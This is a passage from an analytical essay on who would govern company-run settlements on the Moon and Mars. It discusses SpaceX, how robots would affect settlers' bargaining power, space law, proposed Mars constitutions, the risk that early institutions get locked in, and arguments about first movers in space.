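Starbase is therefore weak evidence that SpaceX would rule a Mars colony badly. Its residents may be entirely content, and nobody has shown that the company has mistreated them as residents. But the town shows how easily a company can acquire a friendly government by legal means. SpaceX hired people and housed them near the launch site, and they voted. It could do the same on Mars, where an observer on Earth would see a properly elected council. Musk has said he favours direct democracy for Mars, but even that might not give settlers much independence if they all had the same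 employer and landlord.

Barring SpaceX employees from council votes on the company's business would not work as a safeguard in a town where everyone works for SpaceX, because no council member would be left to vote.

### The Moon first

For most of its history SpaceX talked mainly about Mars, but it now plans to settle the Moon first. In February 2026 Musk said that in less than ten years the company could build a city on the Moon that expands using local materials, while one on Mars would take more than twenty. He said work on the Mars city would begin in about five to seven years. He favored starting with the Moon because ships can leave for it about every ten days, so engineers can fix a mistake and try again without waiting for the planets to line up, as they must for Mars.

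The plan in SpaceX's prospectus starts with landing cargo on the Moon and returning American astronauts there. More crewed flights would follow, then mines, solar power and factories making satellites that carry data centres. SpaceX calls the Moon a "stepping stone" to Mars and wants to use it to test habitats that recycle their air and water, and machines that build without human help. Musk's second share award, of about 302 million shares, depends on the company's value and on huge data centres away from Earth. A lunar factory could help him earn it even if nobody lived on the Moon permanently.

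Robots would also go to Mars before people. In March 2025 Musk hoped to send a Starship there at the end of 2026 carrying Optimus, a humanoid robot made by Tesla, which he also runs. He wrote that people might follow in 2029, though 2031 was more likely. His newer timetable pushes those dates back, and his dates for Mars have often slipped before. By June 2026 Starship had made 12 test flights but had not yet carried customers' payloads into orbit.

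Going to the Moon first should ease concerns about tyranny, because settlers could leave or get outside help more easily there than on Mars. People could also see how the company treated settlers on the Moon before anyone signed up for Mars. But the company might carry over habits and contracts from the Moon to Mars unchanged, including any that were tolerable only because the trip home was short.

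### What robots would do to settlers' bargaining power

Robots could weaken the bargaining power of settlers who are expensive to replace, even if the robots weren't particularly good at any job. Suppose a base of 100 people needs 300 hours of work a day to keep the air, power and food systems running. If 80 people go on strike, the 20 who stay can provide 200 hours by working ten hours each. The company is still 100 hours short and has to settle before something important breaks.

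If the company also has ten robots that each work 20 hours a day at half the speed of a person, they add the equivalent of 100 hours of human work a day, and the base can run indefinitely without the strikers. These numbers are invented, but the example uses only ten slow robots. They only need to do the essential work that loyal staff can't cover.

Robots would also limit pay. Suppose a robot that can do a settler's job costs $300,000 a year, including delivery and repairs, while the settler's air, food and housing cost $250,000. The company would have no financial reason to pay the settler more than $50,000. On Earth, workers can compete with machines more easily because their employers don't have to supply oxygen.

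The distance to Mars would help human workers a little. An operator in Texas can steer a robot on the Moon with a delay of about two and a half seconds between giving a command and seeing the result, which is awkward but workable. A company could therefore use operators on Earth to replace strikers on the Moon. The delay to Mars is far too long for remote steering, so robots there would have to work mostly by themselves or under the direction of people nearby. Those people, and whoever repaired the robots, would have a lot of bargaining power. But there might be only a dozen of them, and a company could keep them happy while ignoring everyone else.

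Sending robots first would change who owned the settlement too. Many Massachusetts families built their own houses and cleared their own fields, so by the time they argued with Winthrop they had property that did not depend on him. Settlers who arrived at a base already built by robots would start as tenants, as Pullman's workers did. The base would not have depended on their labor, so they could not bargain by threatening to withhold it. In return they would get a much safer place to live, perhaps with spare air plants already running, and they could reasonably prefer that.

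More worryingly, a founder whose robots guarded the doors and ran the air plant would need very few loyal humans. Rulers have usually needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse or change sides, as the soldiers did in New South Wales. If the robots took instructions from the company's computers on Earth, the founder would not even have to live in the colony. Although robots would make it harder for a local manager to seize power from the company, they would also help the company rule the settlers against their will.

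The planters Nikolova studied restricted voting rights once they had found other labour, and a founder with robots might do the same, since robots would not need land or a vote. The Mars award complicates the comparison, because Musk would need a million inhabitants for it even if he had no work for most of them. But once they were on Mars, they would be useful to him mainly for reaching that number, and they would still count toward it if they went on strike.

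None of this would follow if the settlers controlled the robots. A household with a machine that could repair its oxygen plant would depend less on the company's engineers, and a cooperative with fifty such machines could maintain a whole district. Robots could give settlers some of the independence that farmers in Virginia got from fifty acres and an axe. For that, settlers would need to own the machines, have spare parts and be able to stop the manufacturer from switching the machines off remotely.

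## Space law and proposed Mars constitutions

Settlers on a company's base would own little of what kept them alive, so much of their protection from the company would have to come from law. Some of that law already exists in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including every major space power. Diplomats drafted it during the Cold War to stop governments from fighting over territory in space, and they gave little thought to people who might live there under an employer.

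### What the treaty requires

Three of its articles matter most to a settler:

- Article II bars countries from claiming territory in space, whether by declaring sovereignty, by occupying the land or in any other way. The United States could build a city on Mars but could not annex the ground under it.
- Article VI makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them.
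- Article VIII gives the country that registers a spacecraft or other launched object "jurisdiction and control" over it and its personnel, even after it lands on another world.

Ships work in much the same way. No country owns the high seas, but Norwegian law applies aboard a ship registered in Norway.

### A settler locked in a storeroom

Suppose an American company's manager on Mars locks a settler in a storeroom for organising a strike. If the United States has registered the habitat, Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty means American law can govern what happens inside it.

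Congress must still have passed a law that reaches that far. One federal statute probably does, because it covers places outside any country's jurisdiction if the offender or the victim is American. Prosecutors could use it to charge the manager with kidnapping. If both people were Canadian, prosecutors would need another law, or Canada would have to act.

Other cases would be harder. The treaty does not define "personnel". An engineer on the payroll surely counts, but a passenger who paid her own fare or a child born on Mars might not. It is also unclear whether any country would have jurisdiction under Article VIII over a dome made of Martian brick, because nobody would have launched it. A company that chose brick to save money might also escape some regulation as a result.

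In the simple case, the prisoner's sister on Earth could ask a federal judge to order the company to release him. The order could reach Mars within minutes. If the company refused to pass it on, the judge could fine the company or jail its executives. The manager would probably obey an instruction from head office, since the company paid his wages and controlled his flight home. The governor of the Dutch Cape gave way to a letter for similar reasons.

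But the judge would first have to find out what had happened. The company might say the settler had tampered with a valve and was a danger to everyone. Ships' captains can lawfully confine a passenger who endangers the vessel, and a base manager would claim the same power. The company would hold the maintenance logs and camera footage, and most of the witnesses would work for it. A cautious judge might well leave the settler in the storeroom, because freeing a real saboteur could kill everyone on the base.

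If the company and the manager both defied the court, nobody could physically enforce its order for at least six months. Bruhns and Haqq-Misra (2016), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Sovereignty on Mars*, expect enforcement to be difficult in the first few colonies and describe a case from Antarctica that shows why. An animal welfare group sued a Japanese company, Kyodo, for killing minke whales in waters that Australia claims as a sanctuary. An Australian court ruled in 2008 that Kyodo had broken Australian law, but nobody enforced the ruling. Japan did not recognise Australia's claim to those waters, and Kyodo had no property in Australia to seize.

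An American court would have much more power over SpaceX, whose factories and launch pads are in the United States. The whaling case would be a closer match if a company moved its business abroad. Bruhns and Haqq-Misra warn that a multinational might structure its operations to avoid the treaty. It could register its habitats in a country that wanted the fees and applied little scrutiny, as many shipowners already do with their ships.

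The treaty would give the prisoner little direct help. It sets up no court, and only governments have rights under it. If he were German, Germany could complain that the United States had failed to supervise its company, but only through diplomacy. Under Article XII, governments can also visit one another's bases on the Moon or Mars if they allow visits in return and give reasonable notice. These visits could become useful inspections on the Moon, where rival bases might be fairly close together. On Mars, an inspector would need to be on the planet already, and the notice would give the manager time to hide evidence.

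### Could the treaty stop a king of Mars?

Jacob Haqq-Misra, the astrobiologist who expects a patchwork of legal agreements on Mars, thinks the Outer Space Treaty would keep Musk from becoming king of Mars even if SpaceX built a city there. The treaty bars countries from owning Martian land and makes governments responsible for their companies. Robert Zubrin of the Mars Society draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Cosmic Log quotes him as saying that the countries that signed "have explicitly signed away their rights to interfere with Mars settlement."

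Zubrin has a point about territory. Britain could send a governor to rule New South Wales because it claimed the land, and no country can lawfully claim land on Mars. But he overstates the case, because countries also promised to supervise their companies in space, and a government can hardly have a duty to supervise a settlement without some right to interfere in it. His reading would better suit a much later settlement, where people had given up their citizenship on Earth and lived in homes they had built from local materials.

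Haqq-Misra has the better legal argument, but a ban on kings would protect settlers less than it seems to. A founder could control them without a title or land by owning the air plant, the homes and the ships, which would be lawful because Article VIII preserves the ownership of objects that people take to another world or build there. Legal scholars also disagree about whether the ban on claiming territory covers private companies, as City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* points out. Haqq-Misra (2015), in *The Transformative Value of Liberating Mars*, himself called the treaty vague about individuals and corporations.

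A country can also leave the treaty on one year's notice, less than half the usual wait between launch opportunities to Mars. An amendment binds only the countries that accept it, so other countries could not use one to make the United States supervise SpaceX more strictly.

### The "free planet" clause

SpaceX has taken a position close to Zubrin's, at least in the Starlink terms that Utrata cites. Customers agree to "recognize Mars as a free planet" beyond the authority of any government on Earth. Disputes about internet service on Mars, or on the way there, fall under "self-governing principles" that the parties will establish in good faith when people settle the planet. The clause goes back at least to a 2020 public test of the service. Williams (2020), in *One of the Terms of Service For Starlink*, reported that disputes on Earth and the Moon then came under Californian law. The company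 has since switched to Texas law.

In *No, Mars is not a free planet, no matter what SpaceX says* (2020), the space lawyer Antonino Salmeri considers the Mars clause void. The United States has promised other countries that it will supervise its companies throughout space, and a private contract cannot cancel that promise. He also sees no legal reason to treat Mars differently from the Moon. He worries most that the first settlers would be too dependent on SpaceX to negotiate fair principles with it in good faith.

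Salmeri is right about the law, since two parties to a contract cannot sign away the authority of a government that isn't a party to it. The Mars clause is also narrow, covering disputes about internet service but not wages or detention, and it is clumsily drafted. The next section of the same terms sends all disputes to an American arbitrator, with no exception for Mars. Starlink's terms for aircraft repeat the Mars clause but send disputes on the Moon to the courts of the country the customer is in, which is unworkable because the Moon has no countries. If a judge struck out the Mars clause, the rest of the contract would survive. The clause seems more like a lawyer's attempt to please the head of the company than a plan for a government.

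Salmeri also argued that regulators would not let SpaceX launch people to Mars with such terms. That seems too strong, because regulators kept licensing SpaceX's rockets during the years it kept the clause, though none of those rockets was taking anyone to Mars.

The same words would do more harm in a settler's ticket or employment contract. An American court would probably still claim jurisdiction, but a settler who had signed might believe that no court could help, and so never contact one.

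Musk has also contradicted the clause. At a rally in Wisconsin in 2025 he said, "I might go to Mars, but that will be part of America." Mora's *Elon Musk Says That Mars Will Be Part of the U.S* compares the remark with the treaty's ban on claiming territory, with which it plainly conflicts. Torre News' *Musk expresses hope to live and die on Mars* (2025) quotes a post from that October in which Musk again called Mars part of America. Settlers might be safer in an American territory than on a free planet, because they would have American courts and constitutional rights. They might not get a full vote, since residents of territories such as Puerto Rico cannot vote for president. But because Musk has called Mars both independent and American, settlers can learn little from his statements about which government they could appeal to.

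### Stopping the supply ships

Governments on Earth could threaten to stop a colony's cargo if its rulers ignored the courts. Salmeri thinks a settlement's dependence on Earth for supplies, technology and staff justifies Earth's authority over it in the early years. Governments could use that authority to prevent violence and protect basic rights. Once the settlement could run itself and had divided power among its institutions, its people could claim independence under the right to self-determination in the United Nations Charter.

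This order is sensible, but he doesn't say who would decide when a settlement is ready. A government that wanted to keep its authority could always say that power was not yet divided enough. The supplies would not necessarily give governments leverage, either. If the founder's company ran the ships, the founder could use cargo to control the settlers. *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?*, by Roxanne Zhu and Haqq-Misra, warns that dependence on supplies from a settlement's host country could also create the conditions for tyranny.

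A government could refuse to license the company's launches, but this would stop shipments of the settlers' food along with anything the ruler wanted. Suppose a colony of 1,000 people has a year's food in store and grows none. If the ruler and 99 loyal staff seize the store, it will feed them for ten years. The other 900 people would starve long before the ruler felt any pressure. The ruler could also tell the settlers, with some justification, that Earth was trying to kill them.

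The threat would weaken as the colony learned to supply itself. If a colony has *M* months of supplies in store and produces a fraction *f* of what it uses, a blockade will exhaust the store in *M*/(1 − *f*) months. With a year's supplies in store:

| Share of needs produced locally | How long the colony could hold out |
|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| 50% | 2 years |
| 90% | 10 years |
| 100% | Indefinitely |

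The calculation applies separately to each thing the colony needs. Settlers who grew all their own food might still import medicines and microchips, and they could hold out only until the first essential supply ran out. Earth could therefore keep some leverage for decades after the colony began feeding itself. But cutting off microchips would be a crude way to enforce a court order, since nobody could predict which machine would fail first or who would be relying on it.

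Governments would do better to keep food, medicine and spare parts moving while withholding things like new equipment or staff the ruler wanted. They could also freeze the founder's assets on Earth, since settlers don't need those to survive. If this pushed the company towards bankruptcy, a court could appoint someone to keep the supply flights going, as American courts have long done with bankrupt railways. These measures would not work against a ruler with nothing left to lose on Earth.

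### Musk's 60% rule

A constitution would have to restrain rulers through people inside the colony, who could act without waiting for a ship to arrive. Musk favours direct democracy, and Williams quotes him saying in 2018 that the early United States needed representatives only because its people could not communicate instantly. In 2016, Musk proposed making laws easier to repeal than to pass. A new law would need the support of 60% of the people, more than 40% could repeal it at any time, and every law would have an expiry date.

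Making laws harder to pass than to repeal, and giving them expiry dates, would be a reasonable way to limit politicians who pass too many laws, but it would work much less well in a town with one big employer. Suppose Mars has 1,000 voters, and 700 of them work for the same company and vote together. A law needs 600 votes, so the company's employees can pass any law they like. Repeal takes 401 votes, which the other 300 voters don't have. Expiry dates don't help them either, because the 700 can renew the law whenever it runs out.

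The company could do a lot with a smaller group. The table assumes that everyone votes and that the employees always vote together.

| Employees among 1,000 voters | Can they pass a law alone? | Can they block or repeal any law? | Can the others repeal a law the employees support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 or fewer | No | No | Yes |
| 401 to 599 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 600 or more | Yes | Yes | No |

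With only 401 loyal votes, the company could repeal every existing law and block every new one. That might be all the power it needed, because a company that owned the homes and the air plant could govern through contracts and would mainly want to avoid laws that limited what it could put in them. If settlers passed a law against cutting off a tenant's air, 401 people could repeal it. Even if nobody tried, it would expire unless 600 people voted to renew it. Settlers with a single landlord might need many laws to protect their freedom, whereas Musk's rule is based on the idea that laws are the main danger to it.

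Sensible safety rules could disappear in the same way. If 41% of people were tired of weekly pressure drills, the drills would end.

The rule has one advantage for critics of the company. If 101 of the 700 employees changed sides, they and the other 300 could repeal any law, whereas ordinary majority voting would require 201 defectors. But the employees would have to trust that their votes were secret, and instant electronic voting would probably run on the company's network. An independent check on the voting software might protect settlers more than any choice of percentages.

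Musk has not said who would interpret the laws, how people could change the 60% rule itself, or what would happen if the company lost a vote and ignored the result. If the 60% rule were an ordinary law, 600 of 1,000 voters could replace it with any other rule. Even if the settlers voted 999 to 1 to reopen a sealed corridor, someone who controlled the door would still have to open it, which is why Cockell's freedom engineering starts with the machinery.

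### An independent Mars

In 2015 Haqq-Misra proposed removing the company altogether. Permanent settlers would give up their citizenship on Earth and become citizens of Mars. Governments, companies and individuals on Earth could not own land there, trade with the settlers or interfere in their politics. They could send gifts but could not ask for anything in return. Any equipment that arrived would permanently belong to Mars.

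Haqq-Misra used SpaceX as his example. If its crew landed first, they could use the planet as they pleased, and the company would lose all control over them and their equipment. If a Chinese crew came next, the two groups would have to work out for themselves how to share land and resources. He wanted to see what a second civilisation would come up with, and admitted he could not predict the result.

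Haqq-Misra's proposed ban on interference from Earth would solve the problem of a founder who rules from there, but it would also remove anyone who could help if a member of the crew took over. A settler locked in a storeroom could not appeal to a foreign court, because the court's intervention would count as interference. Having given up her citizenship, she might also have no country to return to. Haqq-Misra left the settlers to develop their own laws and courts, and he named nobody to enforce the ban.

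He argued that the plan was consistent with the Outer Space Treaty. It avoids national claims to land, but governments have promised to supervise their companies on Mars, and it is hard to see how they could do so without interfering there. Companies also keep ownership of what they take into space, so SpaceX would have to agree to give its equipment away. Few investors would pay for a city on those terms. If the settlers lived on gifts, the donors would have as much leverage as any supplier, since they could stop giving.

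### Voting to leave

A decade later, Haqq-Misra and Zhu examined a more gradual route to self-rule. *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?* uses examples from Earth to argue that any agency planning a settlement should decide in advance when it would recognise a referendum there.

Quebec voted twice on leaving Canada, and the Canadian government took both votes seriously. In 1980 almost 60% of voters chose to stay, and in 1995 the separatists lost by 1.16 percentage points. When Catalonia held a referendum on leaving Spain in 2017, its leaders reported 90% support, but Spain's government called the vote illegal and sent police to stop it. The Spanish constitution required the national parliament to authorise a referendum.

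Quebec is the better model, but even there the rules remain in dispute. Zhu and Haqq-Misra describe 50% plus one vote as the agreed threshold for independence, but that figure comes from Quebec's own law. Canada's Clarity Act of 2000 requires a "clear majority" without giving a number, and lets the federal House of Commons decide after the vote whether the majority was clear enough. Settlers on Mars should want a written agreement that states the percentage and names a court that neither side controls.

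A referendum could also make founder control worse. If 700 of 1,000 voters worked for one company, the company could back independence and escape the only government able to overrule it. Observers on Earth might mistake the 70% majority for a liberation movement. The agreed conditions should therefore cover more than the number of votes. For example, an outside body could check that people could oppose independence without losing their homes, and that someone other than the company owned part of the air supply.

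Zhu and Haqq-Misra's third example is a campaign in rural eastern Oregon to join neighbouring Idaho. Martian settlers might similarly want to swap one host country for another. This could let them escape a bad government without leaving Mars, but even after the switch, the company would still own the habitat and the original country would still have jurisdiction over it.

### Rules between settlements

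If Mars had several settlements, they could restrain one another. Under Bruhns and Haqq-Misra's 2016 plan, each colony could claim the economic use of a limited plot of land, while its people stayed under their host country's law. A temporary tribunal of representatives from other colonies would hear disputes that two colonies could not settle themselves. A Mars Secretariat would help the colonies communicate but would have little power. Bruhns and Haqq-Misra assume that governments would reject a strong central body for Mars, as they did for Antarctica and the Moon.

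These tribunals would hear disputes between colonies, so a settler with a complaint against her own manager would still need a court in the host country. The tribunals would also need enough other colonies to provide judges, and there would be no other colonies when the first settlement began.

*Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, a 2026 paper by Alexander Ferguson and Haqq-Misra, proposes cooperation on a smaller set of problems. Its models are the International Telecommunication Union, which began in 1865 when twenty European states tried to make their telegraph systems work together, and the Universal Postal Union, which grew out of a congress of 22 countries in 1874. Both survived two world wars, largely because they deal with technical matters that every country needs to get right.

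The paper separates a "Survival Layer" of safety standards from an "Operational Layer" of economic and political rules. If a settlement's life support failed, its neighbours could help only if they were listening on the same emergency channel and their equipment fitted its ports. Even rival settlements would have a selfish reason to agree on these standards, since any of them might need rescuing.

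Ferguson and Haqq-Misra deliberately leave out politics inside a settlement, but shared standards could help settlers there too. Someone who fled a bad employer could plug her suit into a neighbouring settlement's air supply. An emergency channel shared by every suit would also let people call for help without going through the manager's office. The neighbouring settlement might still refuse to take her in, because companies might agree to send back workers who owed them money.

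The telecommunication and postal unions have limited power over companies. Private firms can take part in the telecommunication union's work but cannot vote, and the postal union has no direct authority over private carriers. A union for Mars would have to rely on governments to make their companies comply. It could probably get agreement on a standard size for air hoses, because a company that used a different size would put its own people at risk. Free elections would be harder to agree on, because a company could refuse to hold them and still expect to be rescued.

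The table compares the proposals by who would interpret the rules, who could change them and what would happen if the habitat's operator ignored them.

| Proposal | Who interprets it | Who can amend it | If the operator ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's direct democracy | Nobody named | Not stated; perhaps 60% of voters | No remedy |
| Haqq-Misra's independent Mars | Nobody named | Not stated | Settlers on their own, with no help from Earth |
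| Host-country law with tribunals | Courts on Earth; tribunals between colonies | Host country's lawmakers; other governments by treaty | Fines and seizures on Earth |
| Referendum on agreed terms | Host country, unless the terms name someone else | Host country and settlers together | Depends on whether the host country acts |
| Cooperation between settlements | A joint technical body | Member countries, with one vote each | Loss of compatibility with neighbours, which could prevent rescue |

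Of the five, only host-country law gives an individual settler a court that already exists and can reach the operator's property. It is probably the best of them for a small colony, though it depends on a distant government taking an interest.

### Conditions before launch

A government would have the most power over a Mars company before the ships left. Under Article VI it has to authorise the mission, so it could refuse until the company accepted conditions. The company might have to name a court on Earth for settlers' complaints, deposit money that the court could pay out, and give every settler a private radio link to it. The court could then use the deposit to compensate a wrongly imprisoned settler, or to buy her a seat home on another company's ship if there was one.

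The conditions would also need to cover changes of ownership. Otherwise a company could accept them, land its settlers and then sell the habitat to a firm in a country that had made no commitments. A government could reduce this risk by keeping the deposit until a court had approved the buyer.

American officials could write such conditions without waiting for a new treaty. But their government depends on SpaceX's rockets, which would make it hard to insist on them. Many of the future colonists whom the conditions were meant to protect would also be eager to leave and might see them as one more delay.

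## Whether early control could shape the long-run future

Conditions attached to a launch licence would matter far more if a colony's first rules governed people for centuries. Some writers think this could happen, and that the rules could spread from one early settlement to a large part of humanity. They call this lock-in, meaning that institutions or values persist for a very long time and become very hard to change.

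The argument has three premises:

1. A small group will set the colony's first institutions.
2. Those institutions will persist as the colony grows.
3. The colony, or settlements that descend from it, will eventually contain a large share of all people.

If all three are true, a few people will soon make choices that affect billions. Shortly after SpaceX first caught a returning Starship booster in 2024, the Effective Altruism Forum post *value lock in is happening now* argued that this was already under way. It predicted that a tiny number of people would control who goes to Mars and what they do there, and that distance would keep the colony's laws separate from Earth's. Settlers who brought cruelty to animals with them, for example, might multiply it a thousandfold. According to the post, people have a decade or two to influence the outcome, mainly by persuading Musk and others in charge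 of space programmes. That deadline now looks too early, since Musk expects a Mars city to take more than twenty years.

The first premise is the most likely to be true, because somebody has to choose the crew, write the contracts and decide who may open an airlock before anyone leaves Earth. But writing the first rules does not guarantee that they will last. The Virginia Company replaced its colony's original government after three years, and dropped its harshest laws about nine years after introducing them.

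### How quickly newcomers would outnumber the founders

Suppose 100 founders land on Mars at the first launch window, and the number of arrivals doubles at each later window, about 26 months apart. Ignoring births, deaths and departures, the population after *n* windows is 100 × (2ⁿ − 1), and the founders' share is 1/(2ⁿ − 1).

| Launch window | Years since first landing | New arrivals | Total population | Founders' share |
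|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 200 | 300 | 33% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 400 | 700 | 14% |
| 5 | 8.7 | 1,600 | 3,100 | 3% |
| 10 | 19.5 | 51,200 | 102,300 | 0.1% |

Each group of arrivals outnumbers everyone already there. The 200 people who land at the second window could outvote the founders on their first day. To stay in charge, the founders would need to control something that new arrivals do not dilute:

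- **Admission.** If the founders choose the settlers, and 60% of every group supports them, about 60% of the final population will support them too.
- **Rules.** If changing the constitution takes three-quarters of the vote, the founders can block changes by themselves only until the third window. To keep a majority through the tenth, each of them would need more than 1,022 votes.
- **Supplies.** Someone who owns the only air plant still owns it after 102,200 other people have arrived, and now has more customers.

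Founding customs could also survive if newcomers copied them. Suppose each newcomer learns from one randomly chosen resident and has a 90% chance of adopting a custom that resident follows. After ten windows, about 61% of the population would still follow the custom, compared with about 6% if the chance were 50%. People would probably copy a habit that kept them alive, such as checking a neighbour's suit seals, much more readily than a habit of deferring to the founders.

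Slow growth would help the founders. If only 100 people arrived per launch window, the founders would still make up 10% of the population after the tenth window. A founder who wanted to keep control might therefore prefer a small colony, but Musk's Mars share award gives him a reason to want a million people there.

### Evidence from Peru's mines

Former colonies offer some evidence on whether early institutions have lasting effects. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) studies a system of forced labour that Spain imposed in Peru and Bolivia in 1573 and abolished in 1812. The *mita* required more than 200 indigenous communities within a boundary to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, while communities outside it did not have to send anyone.

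Dell compared districts on either side of that boundary, a method called regression discontinuity. She used only a stretch of it in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic make-up were similar on both sides. Records from just before 1573 also showed no difference in local tax rates or population there. If living standards now jump at the old boundary, the mita is a plausible cause. In simplified form, she estimated

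outcome = *α* + *γM* + *f*(location) + other factors,

where *M* is 1 for a district that had to send workers and 0 for one that did not. The term *f*(location) allows for gradual changes across the map, so *γ* measures the jump at the boundary.

She found that household consumption in 2001 was about 25% lower in the former mita districts, and that the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher.

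She explains this by differences in land ownership and roads. Spain had discouraged large private estates in mita districts because they would have competed with the mines for workers. After the mita ended, Peru abolished the communal landholding common in those districts but did not give peasants enforceable titles, and confiscations and revolts followed. Elsewhere, large landowners had secure property and enough influence to get roads built. Small farmers still use those roads to reach markets, although the estates broke up in the 1970s.

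Even if Dell is right, what lasted in Peru was a side effect of Spanish rule that no ruler had to maintain. The rule itself ended in the 1820s. A Mars founder could likewise leave a harmful pattern of debts and property that persists long after people stop obeying the founder. That would be a good reason to write the first contracts carefully, but it is a much weaker claim than that the founder's values would govern Mars forever.

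The statistics are also in dispute. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) argues that many studies of this kind overstate how much their data can prove. Neighbouring places resemble one another, so 250 towns provide much less independent information than 250 unrelated observations would. Conley and Kelly simulated 250 towns with two unrelated, made-up variables. A common method that ignores the resemblance between neighbours found a "significant" link in 38% of the simulations, when it should have done so in about 5%.

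They then reran one leading regression from each of 30 studies in prominent journals. With their corrections, only two still had a statistically significant effect at the usual 5% level. For Dell's study, the *p*-value (the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if there were no effect) rose from 0.001 to 0.321 when they added a simple geographical trend, and to 0.19 under their full method.

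The mita may still have had a lasting effect. Conley and Kelly say the data are too imprecise to settle the question, and they did not retest all of Dell's evidence, which includes a census of schoolchildren's heights and colonial records of landholding. But confident claims that institutions shape societies for centuries have less support than the original studies suggested. Some early rules do last for decades, as the church-membership test for voting did in Massachusetts.

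### Dependence on Earth and later rivals

Even a colony that kept its founding rules would have little effect on the long-run future if it stayed small. Several people made this point in reply to *value lock in is happening now*. One expected Mars landings to follow the pattern of the Moon landings, with a few visits for show and then none for half a century. Another compared Mars with Antarctica, where people have run bases for decades without creating a self-supporting economy.

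The post's author answered that Apollo was too expensive to support a colony, and that SpaceX has designed Starship to be cheap and reusable. This fairly answers the comparison with Apollo, but cheaper rockets would not give settlers anything to sell. A colony might stop growing once its rich founder stopped paying for it.

Another reply accepted that the founders of a Mars colony would probably have a strong influence on it. But the commenter expected the colony to depend on Earth for decades, and thought later arrivals could easily overtake it. On this view, whoever controls the space between the Earth and the Moon in 2050 will have more influence over Mars in 2100 than whoever has put the most people on Mars by 2040. Ships, fuel and cargo for Mars would probably pass through that region, so whoever controls it could help a rival settlement or restrict supplies to an existing one. One company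 might control both the region and the colony, and SpaceX is the obvious candidate.

Arriving first has not always mattered much on Earth either. Norse sailors from Greenland built a settlement in Newfoundland about a thousand years ago, but they soon left, and modern Canada's laws come from people who arrived centuries later.

*Space settlers will favour meat alternatives*, another post on the same forum, argues that early settlers' values will probably persist. Its example is the early environmentalists, whose opposition to nuclear power may still influence green politics. But it concedes that most space settlement might happen much later and have little connection with the first human colonies. Artificial intelligences and digital people could do most of it. The first settlers' constitution would then affect the far future only if those later settlers chose to copy it.

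### The first-mover argument

The strongest claims about early control concern energy and raw materials. *How to Make the Future Better*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that space could provide about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. A country or company that seized enough of that energy could outgrow all the others without fighting them.

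It might do this with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines would mine asteroids and build collectors, which would power more mines and factories. If the amount of equipment doubled every *d* years, someone who started *L* years before a rival would have 2^(*L*/*d*) times as much. With a doubling time of one year, a rival who started five years later would need 32 times the starting investment to catch up.

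The contest for long-run control might have three stages. Someone could win control of Earth first, perhaps by owning the most powerful AI. If nobody did, someone could later control most of the Sun's energy, and the contest could then move to other stars. Whoever won the second stage would have a huge advantage in the third, because they could launch the fastest ships and obstruct everyone else's. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, estimates that sending small craft to every star system in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. If star systems were easy to defend, the first owners might keep them indefinitely.

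This argument depends heavily on the length of the lead. Rivals who could build the same machines would have strong reasons to start at once, and if the amount of equipment doubled every year, a one-month lead would give the leader only about 6% more. Growth would also slow if a rare material ran short or the factories could not get rid of their heat. A mining company might hide its plans for a while by calling its collectors a power supply for the mines, but its competitors would be watching. If growth on Earth were equally fast, someone might win there before anyone had built much in space.

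The more basic problem for a small colony is that the first mover would not need settlers. Robots could run the mines while the owners lived on Earth. Mars would not be an especially good base either, since it gets less than half as much sunlight per square metre as Earth's orbit. An asteroid-mining company with no human employees in space could be far more dangerous in this respect than a Martian town of 5,000 under an authoritarian leader.

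Governments could still reduce the danger. Forethought suggests restricting offworld resource grabs and perhaps delaying large-scale settlement and mining. These restrictions would be easier to agree on before a company had invested billions of dollars in asteroid mines.

### Deudney's case against settling space

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, who wrote *Dark Skies* (2020), fears that settling space would make war and tyranny more likely. He supports more space science, defence against asteroids and satellites that monitor arms treaties, but opposes human colonies, mining and the construction of huge structures in space. Crawford, a planetary scientist at Birkbeck College in London, responds to the book.

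He bases his argument about war on the lack of any authority above independent states. Colonies could fight one another or Earth over resources, as countries do now, but with more destructive weapons. Anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Over a very long time, settlers might evolve into beings who had little in common with humans and could threaten humanity's survival.

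Deudney expects tyranny in colonies partly because, like Cockell, he thinks a lethal environment favours strict control. He also thinks that colonies could make Earth less free. He has argued that nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pandemics almost certainly require some form of world government. A world government with no outside enemies would not need to prepare for war. If colonies became independent powers, it would have rivals, and frightened people often give up rights in return for protection.

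These dangers belong mostly to a later stage of settlement. A few hundred settlers who needed food from Earth would be foolish to attack it, and containing them would not require a police state on Earth. Deudney's case is stronger for large, self-sufficient colonies with their own industry. He told Crawford that he favours waiting "at least the next several centuries" to settle space, in the hope that people will govern themselves better by then.

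### Crawford's federal answer

Crawford agrees that a free-for-all in space would be dangerous, but he thinks people have to solve the same problem on Earth whether or not they leave it. He would begin by strengthening the United Nations' role in space, perhaps with a world space agency. In the long run he wants a federal world government that could expand to include other planets. Mars would then run its own affairs, while a higher government settled disputes between worlds.

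His model is the United States, which grew from 13 states to 50. He argues that a Martian colony could join a federation much as Hawaii joined the union in 1959. Distance would be less of an obstacle than it looks, because radio signals reach Mars in minutes, whereas a message from New Hampshire to Georgia could take weeks in 1787. Local rulers would find it hard to overturn settlers' rights if each colony belonged to the federation from its founding.

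Crawford uses the same example to answer Robert Zubrin, who expects migrants to choose free settlements and so keep them free. Crawford points out that most immigrants to the United States moved to a country that already had a stable government and constitutional rights. They might have found North America much less attractive if it had been a collection of small warring states.

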